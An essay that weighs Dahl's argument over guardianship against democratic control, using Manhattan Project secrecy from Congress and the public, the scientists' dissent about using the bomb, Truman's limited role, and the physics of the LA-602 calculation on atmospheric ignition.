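# Secret Government Decisions on Nuclear Risk, and Whether Experts or Citizens Should Decide

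## What guardianship, democratic control and secrecy mean

Since 1942, small groups of scientists, military officers and political leaders have decided whether to build nuclear weapons, where to test them and who may order their use. Some of those decisions exposed whole populations to dangers that hardly anyone outside the groups had heard of. Much of this happened in the United States, a democracy whose citizens could vote their leaders out. These decisions raise a question older than nuclear weapons, which is whether a few people may accept a risk on behalf of everyone else without telling them it exists. People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, which a handful of companies develop largely in secret and which some people want governments to take over.

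Basic physics explains how a few people could put so many others at risk. Atomic bombs work by fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom, such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. In a bomb, this chain reaction takes about a millionth of a second. The fragments are radioactive, and wind can carry them far as fallout. Fusion is the reverse process, in which light nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, join into heavier ones and release energy. It requires temperatures of many millions of degrees, so a hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to start it. Unlike a pure fission bomb, a hydrogen bomb has no obvious limit on its size.

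### Rule by guardians

The classic case for letting a few decide is in Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC. It describes a city whose rulers, the guardians, train for decades and govern because they alone understand what is good for it. In *On Democracy*, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) wrote that this idea has always been democracy's major rival. He used "guardianship" to mean rule by a minority that is considered specially qualified and that the people cannot remove from power.

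Supporters of guardianship can accept that everyone's good counts equally and claim only that most people are bad at working out how to achieve it. They usually compare governing to medicine or flying a plane. A sick person wants the best physician, and passengers do not vote on how to land, so supporters argue that a state should also be run by the people most skilled at it.

Confucius held a similar view a century before Plato, and Lenin used a version of the argument when he claimed power for a vanguard party on the ground that it had special knowledge of the laws of history. Many corrupt and brutal regimes have also borrowed the idea. Dahl did not think this refuted it, because democratic ideals would also look poor if judged by everyone who had invoked them. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture condensed from the book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) conceded that probably nothing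 supports the guardians' case better than nuclear weapons, since few subjects are as complicated and none could do so much harm to so many people.

According to Dahl, a person needs three qualities to deserve that kind of power. The first is moral competence, the capacity to judge which ends and risks are right to accept. The second is instrumental knowledge, the technical and factual knowledge of how to reach an end and what will follow. The third is virtue, in an old sense that means a settled disposition to seek the common good rather than one's own.

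Suppose a government must decide whether to threaten to destroy an enemy's cities in order to prevent a war. Engineers can estimate whether the missiles would arrive, and analysts can estimate how many people would die. But it takes moral judgment to decide whether threatening those people's lives is acceptable, and how large a risk of catastrophe is worth taking for peace and independence. An adviser who got all of that right might still recommend whatever suited their own career or branch of the armed forces. A guardian therefore needs technical knowledge, moral judgment and a commitment to the public good, and Dahl set out these requirements to argue that no group meets all three.

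### Delegated and alienated authority

A democracy can still rely on experts. Dahl used the example of a doctor. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still be in charge, because the doctor diagnoses and recommends, and the patient agrees, refuses or finds another doctor. The patient has delegated authority to the doctor and can take it back. But if the patient signs a paper that lets the doctor choose and carry out any treatment from then on, with no right of refusal, the patient has alienated that authority, meaning that in practice the patient cannot get it back. Dahl wrote that when a whole people does this with its government, its only remedy is revolution.

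A patient can end up in the same position without signing anything, if the doctor never mentions that the treatment sometimes kills. The patient is free to leave at any time but sees no reason to. Dahl thought that something like this had happened with nuclear weapons. In a passage from his 1985 book, reproduced by Foreign Policy In Focus, he argues that if most citizens know too little even to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate a decision, they have lost control of it, and "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship". Dahl had complexity in mind here more than concealment, but concealment has the same effect faster, because citizens can at least study a subject that is complicated but not secret.

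More recent work makes the same idea part of the definition of democracy. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, the political scientist Sterre van Buuren follows the theorist Josiah Ober in holding that delegation is democratic only as long as citizens can remove their representatives, choose between distinct candidates and know enough to judge them. Regular elections can satisfy the first two conditions while secrecy denies citizens the knowledge they need for the third.

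### What a democratic process requires

To say how much harm secrecy does, one needs some standard for democratic decisions. Dahl worked one out by imagining a small association whose members regard each other as equally qualified to take part in running it. Their way of making decisions would have to provide:

1. Effective participation: before the association adopts a policy, all members have an equal and effective opportunity to tell the others what they think it should be.
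2. Voting equality: every member has an equal and effective opportunity to vote, and all votes count the same.
3. Enlightened understanding: within reasonable limits of time, each member has an equal and effective opportunity to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences.
4. Control of the agenda: the members, and nobody else, decide which matters come up for decision, and they can reopen a policy whenever they choose.

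For states, Dahl added a fifth criterion, that the citizen body should include practically all adults. The criteria are standards for measuring governments, and he did not believe that any government had ever fully met them or was likely to.

The need for the fourth is the least obvious, and Dahl explained it with a story. The largest property owners in the association would like their votes to count for more, but they know that the others will never agree. So they propose a constitution with free discussion and equal votes, but under which the meeting may only consider matters that an executive committee has already put on the agenda. Only the largest property owners may sit on that committee. All members then have an equal vote, but nothing that the largest owners dislike ever comes up.

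Secrecy always damages enlightened understanding, because people cannot weigh the consequences of a policy when the relevant facts are in documents they may not read. If they know the subject exists, they can still argue about it, press for answers and vote for a candidate who promises some. When the subject itself is secret, they also lose effective participation, because they cannot offer an opinion on a question they have never heard of. They lose control of the agenda as well. Dahl's property owners needed a constitutional rule to keep a subject out of the meeting, but officials can keep it off the agenda simply by hiding it. Voting equality is the only criterion still met, and it matters little when no vote bears on the decision.

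### Shallow and deep secrets

It therefore matters a great deal whether outsiders know that a secret exists. Governments keep many secrets by classifying documents. Once an official marks a document as classified, only people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work may read it. Classified American documents are marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much harm disclosure would do. Information about the design of nuclear weapons has its own category, Restricted Data. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, this information is secret from the moment it is created, whether or not anyone has marked it.

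US agencies reported more than 23 million classification actions in fiscal year 2008, according to *Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010). Yet anyone can read the executive order that sets the general rules for classifying documents, so the public knows broadly what kinds of information the government withholds.

Pozen took the distinction between shallow and deep secrets from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding something, and deep when they do not know that there is anything to ask about. In Scheppele's example, a boss held a closed meeting last week about an employee's performance. If the employee knows about the meeting but not what people said there, its contents are a shallow secret. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, they are a deep one. The difference matters for requests for government records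 under the US Freedom of Information Act because, as the blog Unredacted (2010) points out, it is hard to request information that one does not know exists.

A secret can be deep for the public and no secret at all for a committee of Congress, so Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know that there is a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. His running example is a plot by the Central Intelligence Agency to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a few more intelligence officers changes little, since they have similar training and loyalties, but telling a few Justice Department lawyers might stop the plot, because assassination is illegal and their job is to enforce the law. If the public hears about the plot the morning after the killing, Pozen would still call it a deep secret, because nobody outside had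 a chance to influence the decision.

How deep a secret looks depends on how one describes it. Everyone expected a country at war to be developing weapons, so the wartime atomic bomb programme was a shallow secret if described simply as weapons development. But hardly anyone could have expected a weapon based on nuclear energy, and under that narrower description the secret was deep. Pozen leaves open which description to use. For the question of who may accept a risk, the narrower one seems right, because people cannot object to a danger if they know only that their government is probably doing something in secret.

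The same problem limits the best democratic defence of secrecy, which is that the public can consent to it in advance. A government cannot ask voters to approve a particular secret without revealing it, but voters can approve a type of secret. Pozen thinks that officials who stay within such a mandate and submit to review afterwards have a fair claim to be acting democratically. Americans expect their government to run undercover agents and hide the agents' names, for example. But although they had agreed to military secrecy, they did not expect the government to carry out radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War, and it is a stretch to say that they had consented to keeping those experiments secret.

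### Secrecy about methods and secrecy about risks

Officials may hide a method, such as the design of a bomb, or they may hide the fact that people are in danger. They usually hide a method because an enemy could use it. That is a strong reason, and the public can still argue about whether the bomb should exist. When officials hide a danger, the public cannot debate whether to accept it. Officials may also hide only the size of a danger, so that people know in general terms that something is hazardous but cannot see the only serious estimate of the odds.

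A recent case shows the difference between keeping the details of a danger secret and keeping its existence secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies' unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. But the public now knows that the problem exists, and anyone who runs a computer system can start moving it to newer standards that do not have the same weaknesses. For some time before the statement, the existence of the problem was secret too. The companies had made the discoveries "in recent months", told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They say that there was no immediate threat to the public, but almost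 nobody else knew enough at the time to ask whether there was.

Officials may have good reason to hide even the existence of a risk, at least for a while. Pozen imagines that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, learns of an outbreak of an unknown virus but does not yet know how dangerous it is or how it spreads. An announcement might let people protect themselves, or it might cause a panic and turn neighbours against the sick. If the virus proves harmless, silence will look wise. Pozen replies that the agency knows a great deal about viruses but has no special skill at weighing a panic against the precautions that people might have taken. If it tells no one, it makes that choice for the whole country without even the president knowing there was one to make.

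## Who knew about the atomic bomb before Hiroshima, 1942 to 1945

### Hiding the money

In October 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's war research, to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible and what it would cost. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt indicated that he could find a way to pay for it. On 28 December 1942 he approved full-scale factories, based on a report in which Bush itemised about $500 million of spending. Atomic Archive puts the total cost by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion.

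The Army ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, who let people know only what they needed for their own jobs. The rule also covered members of Congress, and nobody could get information "solely by virtue of his commission or official position". It was easy to enforce on Congress at first, because the War Department could pay for the bomb with money Congress had already voted for the Army's Corps of Engineers.

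In early 1944, the project's leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*. They could no longer take that much from existing funds without explaining it to someone, so Roosevelt told Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Army chief of staff General George Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

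On 18 February 1944 Stimson, Bush and Marshall went to see the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the House majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. Stimson went through the project's history and cost, Bush described how destructive the bomb was likely to be, and Marshall explained how it might help to win the war. In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators, Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. All of them promised to support the project and keep it secret.

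That makes seven legislators out of 531. Some accounts give eight, including the introduction to *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Statecraft's interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson. Edmondson herself says "seven or eight". The official history names seven people and is the safer guide. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), the historian Barton Bernstein complained that Edmondson's original article contained errors and mostly repeated what scholars already knew.

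According to Edmondson's interview, Congress authorised $800 million for the bomb in 1944 under the heading "expediting production", inside a large military spending bill. Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found that nobody had asked about it. Congressional leaders had promised to prevent questions, and they told other members that the money was for the war effort and was not to be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

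The seven leaders could in principle have said no, but they heard the case only from the people who wanted the money, and they had promised not to discuss it with anyone who might have disagreed. Thomas later wrote that he had never heard the word "fission" before the meeting. Another senator got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell his staff where he was going.

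### Congressman Engel's questions

By early 1945 it was becoming harder to keep the project secret from Congress. The best evidence is the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), which Under Secretary Robert Patterson sent to Stimson on 25 February. Patterson called it "a constant problem" to get money from Congress while protecting the secret. About 120,000 people were working at the project's sites, and members of Congress were hearing from constituents about waste and expensive housing. Patterson noticed a "growing restlessness and impatience" among members because of the project's size and cost, and because they could get no official information about what it was.

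Two weeks earlier, Patterson had asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department funds into "expediting production". In a closed session, he explained that the money was for the Manhattan District, a project of the utmost secrecy that the president had ordered. When members asked about the cost, he said the department had already spent $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several more questions, and the members raised no objection.

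Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, was less cooperative. He liked to inspect Army sites for waste. On 24 February 1945, Patterson and Groves met him and two friendlier congressmen, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson had talked Engel out of visiting the project a year earlier. This time, Engel said he had a duty to find out what the War Department was spending public money on, and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he himself did not know what the project was. He also told Engel that he had been indiscreet in dictating a letter about it to a stenographer.

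Patterson recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing. "I believe that this will satisfy him for the time being," he wrote. Engel agreed not to object on the House floor in return for a promise that he could visit some of the sites. In May he and four other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and came home convinced that the government had spent the money well. Congress therefore exercised some oversight of the building work, but no committee of either house considered whether the United States should use the weapon.

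The Senate's main watchdog, Senator Harry Truman's committee investigating waste in war production, was told even less. The committee had decided to visit the project's plutonium works near Pasco, Washington, but Patterson's memorandum records that the War Department refused the visit. Stimson had asked Truman in June 1943 to stop making inquiries, and Truman had agreed.

Engel and Truman knew that the War Department was hiding something, so the secret was a shallow one for them, and they could press the department for answers. Most of their colleagues had voted for "expediting production" without suspecting that the phrase concealed anything.

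### Keeping it from everyone else

The public knew even less. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects. The project's security staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Late that year, several Tennessee papers repeated a general's remark that a local plant was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war, and the censors got the story withdrawn. Most of the project's workers did not know what their plant was making. Officials at one uranium plant gave workers a plausible but false explanation.

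Keeping 120,000 people quiet was hard. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports that security officers handled more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, most of them apparently careless talk. Some Protestant ministers in the South preached about the power of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless Bible college pamphlet.

The officers found no German spies, and they missed the most damaging Soviet spies until after the war. One of these, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviets much technical information from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The Soviet government therefore knew far more about the bomb than almost anyone in Congress.

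### Dissent among those who knew

In May 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientists, to advise on atomic energy and the use of the bomb. He seems to have grasped how much was at stake. According to minutes quoted on the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he opened the 31 May meeting by saying that the project went beyond weapons and amounted to "a new relationship of man" to the universe.

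The committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a "dual target", meaning a military installation or war plant with homes around or beside it. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) quotes this recommendation and the opinion of the committee's Scientific Panel, four leading physicists who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos. The physicists could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised.

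Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed with the committee. In June the physicist James Franck and six colleagues finished the Franck Report. They argued that other countries would soon be able to build bombs too, so the only real protection was an international agreement to control them. They thought that if the United States destroyed a city without warning, nobody would trust it to lead such an agreement, and an arms race would follow. They proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from other countries.

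The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American programme by getting Albert Einstein to write to Roosevelt in 1939, tried to appeal to the president. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, begins "Discoveries of which the people of the United States are not aware". Szilard and about 70 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. The petition also circulated outside Chicago, and Howard Gest recalls in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that he signed it at Oak Ridge.

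The best evidence of what the scientists thought is a poll of the Chicago laboratory, in which about 150 of some 250 scientists voted. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported the count to Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring a quick surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
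| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

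Daniels dated the vote to Thursday 18 July, but that day was a Wednesday, and other accounts put the vote on 12 July, before the first test of a bomb on the 16th. A more serious problem is that the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean bombing a remote naval base or an attack much like the one on Hiroshima. Compton told the Army that this option matched his own preference, although he had also signed the Scientific Panel's opinion. Still, 72% wanted some kind of demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use of the bomb, and only 15% were content for it to be used in whatever way was most effective militarily.

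Everyone who voted had far more of what Dahl calls instrumental knowledge than the politicians did. They still disagreed, because physics could not settle whether it was right to kill people without warning to save others.

Few of the scientists' reservations about the bomb reached the president. When Szilard tried to see Truman in May 1945, the White House sent him to James Byrnes, a member of the Interim Committee, who was unmoved. Szilard's petition went through Army channels, and Groves did not pass it to Stimson's office until 1 August, when Truman was at the Potsdam Conference in Germany. According to WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, Truman never knew of the scientists' reservations.

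### What Truman knew

Truman became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and only then learned about the atomic bomb project he had agreed not to investigate. Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing on 25 April. Two days earlier, Groves had written in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the bomb should help to win the war sooner, "with a saving in American lives and treasure".

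There is very little documentary evidence that Truman ever weighed an invasion of Japan against the bomb and chose the bomb, according to an essay on Not Even Past, a history site. It is certain only that he did not stop a process already under way. Some historians had doubted the familiar account of his decision for years before the essay appeared.

Wellerstein (2025) argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman did not take part in the decision to use the bomb, and that he misunderstood the one related decision he did make. The military planners' first choice of target was Kyoto, the old capital, but Stimson wanted to spare it, and Truman sided with him when they discussed it at Potsdam. Truman then wrote in his journal that they had agreed on a "purely military" target, and that the victims would be soldiers and sailors, "not women and children". In Wellerstein's reading, Truman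 thought he had chosen a military base over a city. Hiroshima had an army headquarters, but it was a city full of civilians.

Wellerstein also thinks the bombing of Nagasaki, three days after Hiroshima, surprised Truman. The next day Truman ordered that there be no more atomic attacks without his express permission, and spoke of his horror at killing so many people.

Much of this depends on taking Truman's journal at face value. He may have known what Hiroshima was and written something easier to live with. In his summary for Next Big Idea Club, *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein says only that the misunderstanding is "more likely than not", and in *Q&A* he told Will Thomas (2026) that he tries to say when he is making an interpretive leap. Another of his findings does not depend on what Truman was thinking. Stimson and Marshall approved the final order for the attacks, and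 Wellerstein has seen no evidence from the time that Truman was ever shown it.

Wellerstein's book has mostly persuaded reviewers. In *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Eric Ross calls the argument about 1945 the book's most original and provocative, and his main complaint is that the chapters on the following years are thinner. John Lauder, a former intelligence official, thinks Wellerstein makes a strong case about the target. In his review, *The Burden of the Bomb*, he is surprised that the book leaves out the political scientist Warner Schilling's idea that presidents often decide without actually choosing, since it fits so well. In *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2025), a friend of Wellerstein's finds that the book's account fits the timeline better than the usual story, which comes largely from an article Stimson published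 in 1947 to justify the bombings.

If Wellerstein is right, secrecy and the habit of delegation kept voters and Congress out of the decision and also left Truman, the only elected official in the chain of command, with a false idea of what his subordinates were about to do. Voters could have removed him in 1948 for bombing Hiroshima, but they would have been holding him responsible for a choice he had barely made.

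### The case for secrecy, and whether later approval counts

The project's leaders had good reasons for secrecy, at least to begin with. They wanted to keep Germany from speeding up its own work or sabotaging theirs, and to surprise the enemy if the bomb was ready in time. Einstein's letter had warned Roosevelt that Germany might already be working on one. The fear was reasonable, but the German effort had foundered by mid-1942. The Americans had little reliable intelligence about it and, according to Gosling (1999) in *The Manhattan Project*, found out only in 1944, through an intelligence mission called ALSOS.

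Even Franck came to accept much of the case for secrecy. In September 1945 he said the Army officers had been unrelenting about it and that "we have to admit that they had to be", although the secrecy had wasted talent and time. But protecting the bomb's design from Germany did not require keeping the scientists' objections from the president.

By the end of 1944 the fear of a German bomb had largely gone, but the project carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, though few of his colleagues seem to have asked whether they should continue. Richard Feynman, who stayed, admitted decades later that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

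Japan did not have the resources to build a bomb, so the main military reason left for secrecy was surprise. Surprise justified secrecy only for someone who had already decided to attack without warning, and Franck and Szilard disputed that decision.

Defenders of the secrecy can also point out that most Americans approved of the bombings once they knew about them. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85% approved and 10% disapproved. In a Roper poll that autumn, which offered more choices, about 54% said they would have used the two bombs just as the government did, and 23% wished the government had quickly dropped more before Japan could surrender. Another 14% would have dropped one on an unpopulated area first, and fewer than 5% would not have used the bomb at all.

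These polls are decent evidence that a majority would have said yes if the government had asked them in July. A government's secret decision wrongs people less if most of them would have wanted it than if they would have hated it.

But it is weak evidence of what an informed public would have said. PBS's documentary *Bombshell* traces Americans' first impressions of the bomb to press releases by a single *New York Times* journalist who was secretly working for the War Department. Truman's announcement described Hiroshima as an army base. In *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project*, Kaplan (2023) reports from declassified documents that Groves misled both Congress and the public about radiation, at first out of ignorance and later deliberately. People were also answering just as a terrible war was ending, apparently because of the bomb.

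The Chicago scientists, who had voted earlier and chosen among several options, gave very different answers. They were not typical Americans, but the Franck Report had warned in June that an informed public might not support the United States being the first to use the bomb, since polls showed that Americans opposed using poison gas even if it would shorten the war.

Approval afterwards would not be consent even if it were fully informed. A patient cured by an operation that nobody mentioned may be delighted, but never had the chance to refuse it. It is also easy to approve of a gamble after it has paid off. And people can approve only of what they have heard about. Nobody who answered Gallup's poll in August 1945 could have known that the bomb's designers had once had to work out whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

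## The calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

### Teller's question

In July 1942 Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists at the University of California, Berkeley, to work on the physics of an atomic bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi had suggested to him in 1941 that an atomic explosion might heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused.

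One day Teller asked what a bomb would do to the air. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy if they fuse. If a bomb made some of this nitrogen fuse, and that heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer "got quite excited" about this. Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, then his superior. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024) in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Compton drove him to a holiday house on a lake in Michigan, where they agreed that they needed more experiments to be sure. The science writer Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, dates this meeting to July 1943, but Bethe, Wiescher and Langanke all put it in 1942.

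Meanwhile, Bethe examined the problem. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide fast enough to get through this electrical barrier. A hydrogen nucleus has one proton and a nitrogen nucleus has seven, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. Bethe found it "just incredibly unlikely" that nitrogen nuclei would get through. He said this quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan.

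### What the physicists knew before the test

Bethe was remembering events from half a century earlier, and there is little evidence from the time. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the problem in 1943, but historians know it only from references in other documents.

The report people usually cite is LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, on 16 July 1945. Some popular accounts wrongly say it came out six months before the test. It probably follows much the same reasoning as the wartime work, but it isn't evidence of how carefully anyone had checked that reasoning before Trinity.

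A letter from Teller to Fermi in October 1945 is better evidence. Teller wrote that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at the first atomic test, because the physicists' conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so it suited him to make the earlier risk look larger. Still, he probably would not have written this if everyone had known since 1942 that ignition was impossible. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke conclude that the physicists could not strictly call ignition impossible.

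Just before Trinity, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe said that Fermi did not believe it would and was only trying to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that the device that started the chain reaction would fail. Foresight Institute's *Nuclear Risks*, a summary of a talk by the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, reports instead that Fermi was worried and put the chance of a disastrous "miracle" at 10%. The same summary wrongly dates the first atomic bomb test to 1954, so it is poor evidence for what Fermi said in 1945.

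At least one observer had a moment of doubt. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior administrator of the government's war research, had expected a quick flash, but the light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. He wrote that he instantly thought something had gone wrong, and that the nuclear burning of the atmosphere, which people had joked about a few minutes before, had actually happened.

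### How LA-602 compares energy gained with energy lost

A fire spreads only if the burning material heats its surroundings faster than the heat escapes. LA-602 applies the same test to nitrogen. For air that is already extremely hot, it compares the energy fusion would add with the energy the air would radiate away.

The gain depends on how often nuclei fuse and how much energy each fusion releases. LA-602 assumes that each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield when two nitrogen nuclei become a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. Physicists calculate how often nuclei fuse using the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. LA-602 assumes a cross section of about 2 barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). This is roughly the nuclei's full physical size, so LA-602 in effect assumes that every collision causes a fusion.

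Physicists also measure very high temperatures in MeV, and 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees Celsius. At that temperature, nitrogen nuclei approach each other at an average of about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, or 6% of the speed of light. Ordinary air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre. The energy gained per nucleus is then:

½ × (4 × 10¹⁹) × (2 × 10⁻²⁴) × (1.9 × 10⁹) × 17.7 ≈ 1.3 million MeV per second

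The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

The hot air loses energy through its electrons. Fast nuclei collide with the electrons and heat them. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays, called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). The surrounding air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy far away and do little to heat the next layer of air.

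The report's "safety factor" is the energy lost divided by the energy gained. If it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher quotes the passage that has worried readers ever since: the factor "decreases rapidly with the initial temperature" and falls to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. So for every 1.3 million MeV that a nucleus gained in a second, the air would radiate away about 2 million.

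The factor falls because the electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei. As the nuclei speed up, more of them get through the electrical barrier, and fusion grows faster than radiation. Fusion cannot keep growing faster for long, because the cross section stops growing once nearly every collision counts as a fusion. LA-602 found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

Most of the real safety margin was in the assumptions rather than in the factor of 1.6, which looks small when the whole planet is at stake. The three physicists had a policy of exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure. They gave every reaction the full 17.7 MeV, although some would release less, and assumed that all the energy stayed where fusion produced it. Their cross section of 2 barns was also high, since the cross section had peaked at about an eighth of a barn when physicists fired neutrons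 at nitrogen. If only one collision in ten caused a fusion, the same calculation would give a safety factor of 16.

They also checked reactions between nitrogen and hydrogen, in case an explosion over the sea raised large clouds of steam, and found that these reactions would add little.

Compton scattering gave further protection. In a small hot region, X-rays escape without hitting anything. In a large one, many of them strike hot electrons on the way out and, on average, gain energy from them. The hot air therefore loses energy faster as the burning region grows. LA-602 estimated that this would stop the reaction before it had spread far compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

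Even so, the physicists were less confident at the end of the report than at the beginning. They could not rule out that the air might keep burning in some more complicated way. They warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination. They thought it unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, but because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called more work "highly desirable".

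### How large a bomb it would have taken

All of this concerns what happens once the air is hot enough. LA-602 also examines whether a bomb could heat the air that much, and there the margin of safety is enormous.

The bomb would have to heat a large volume of air, because the particles that fusion produces travel some distance before they give up their energy, and most of them would escape from a small hot region. LA-602 uses a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons.

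At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so all the nuclei together have about 6 × 10³² MeV. Heating the electrons brings the total to roughly 7.5 × 10³² MeV. Splitting one kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so supplying the total would require splitting about 1.5 million kilograms, or 1,500 tonnes.

The plutonium core of the Trinity bomb weighed 6.15 kilograms, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Section 8.0 The First Nuclear Weapons*. Heating the sphere would therefore take the plutonium of about 240,000 such bombs, even if all of it split and all the energy went into the air. Far more real bombs would be needed, because only about a sixth of Trinity's core split and a fission bomb puts much of its energy into radiation. The required energy equals about 29,000 megatons of TNT, more than 500 times the yield of the largest bomb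 ever exploded, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba of 1961. If LA-602 was right, a fire started with that much energy would still have gone out.

So the physics was right by a wide margin. But LA-602 noted that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because burning deuterium puts less of its energy into radiation. The government built an accelerator at Oak Ridge, which began work in 1952, to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that the nuclei fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody directly told them why anyone wanted the numbers.

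### Three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, about a conversation with Compton. She quoted him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the key passage, in which Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in one million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

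The number has had an untidy life since. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

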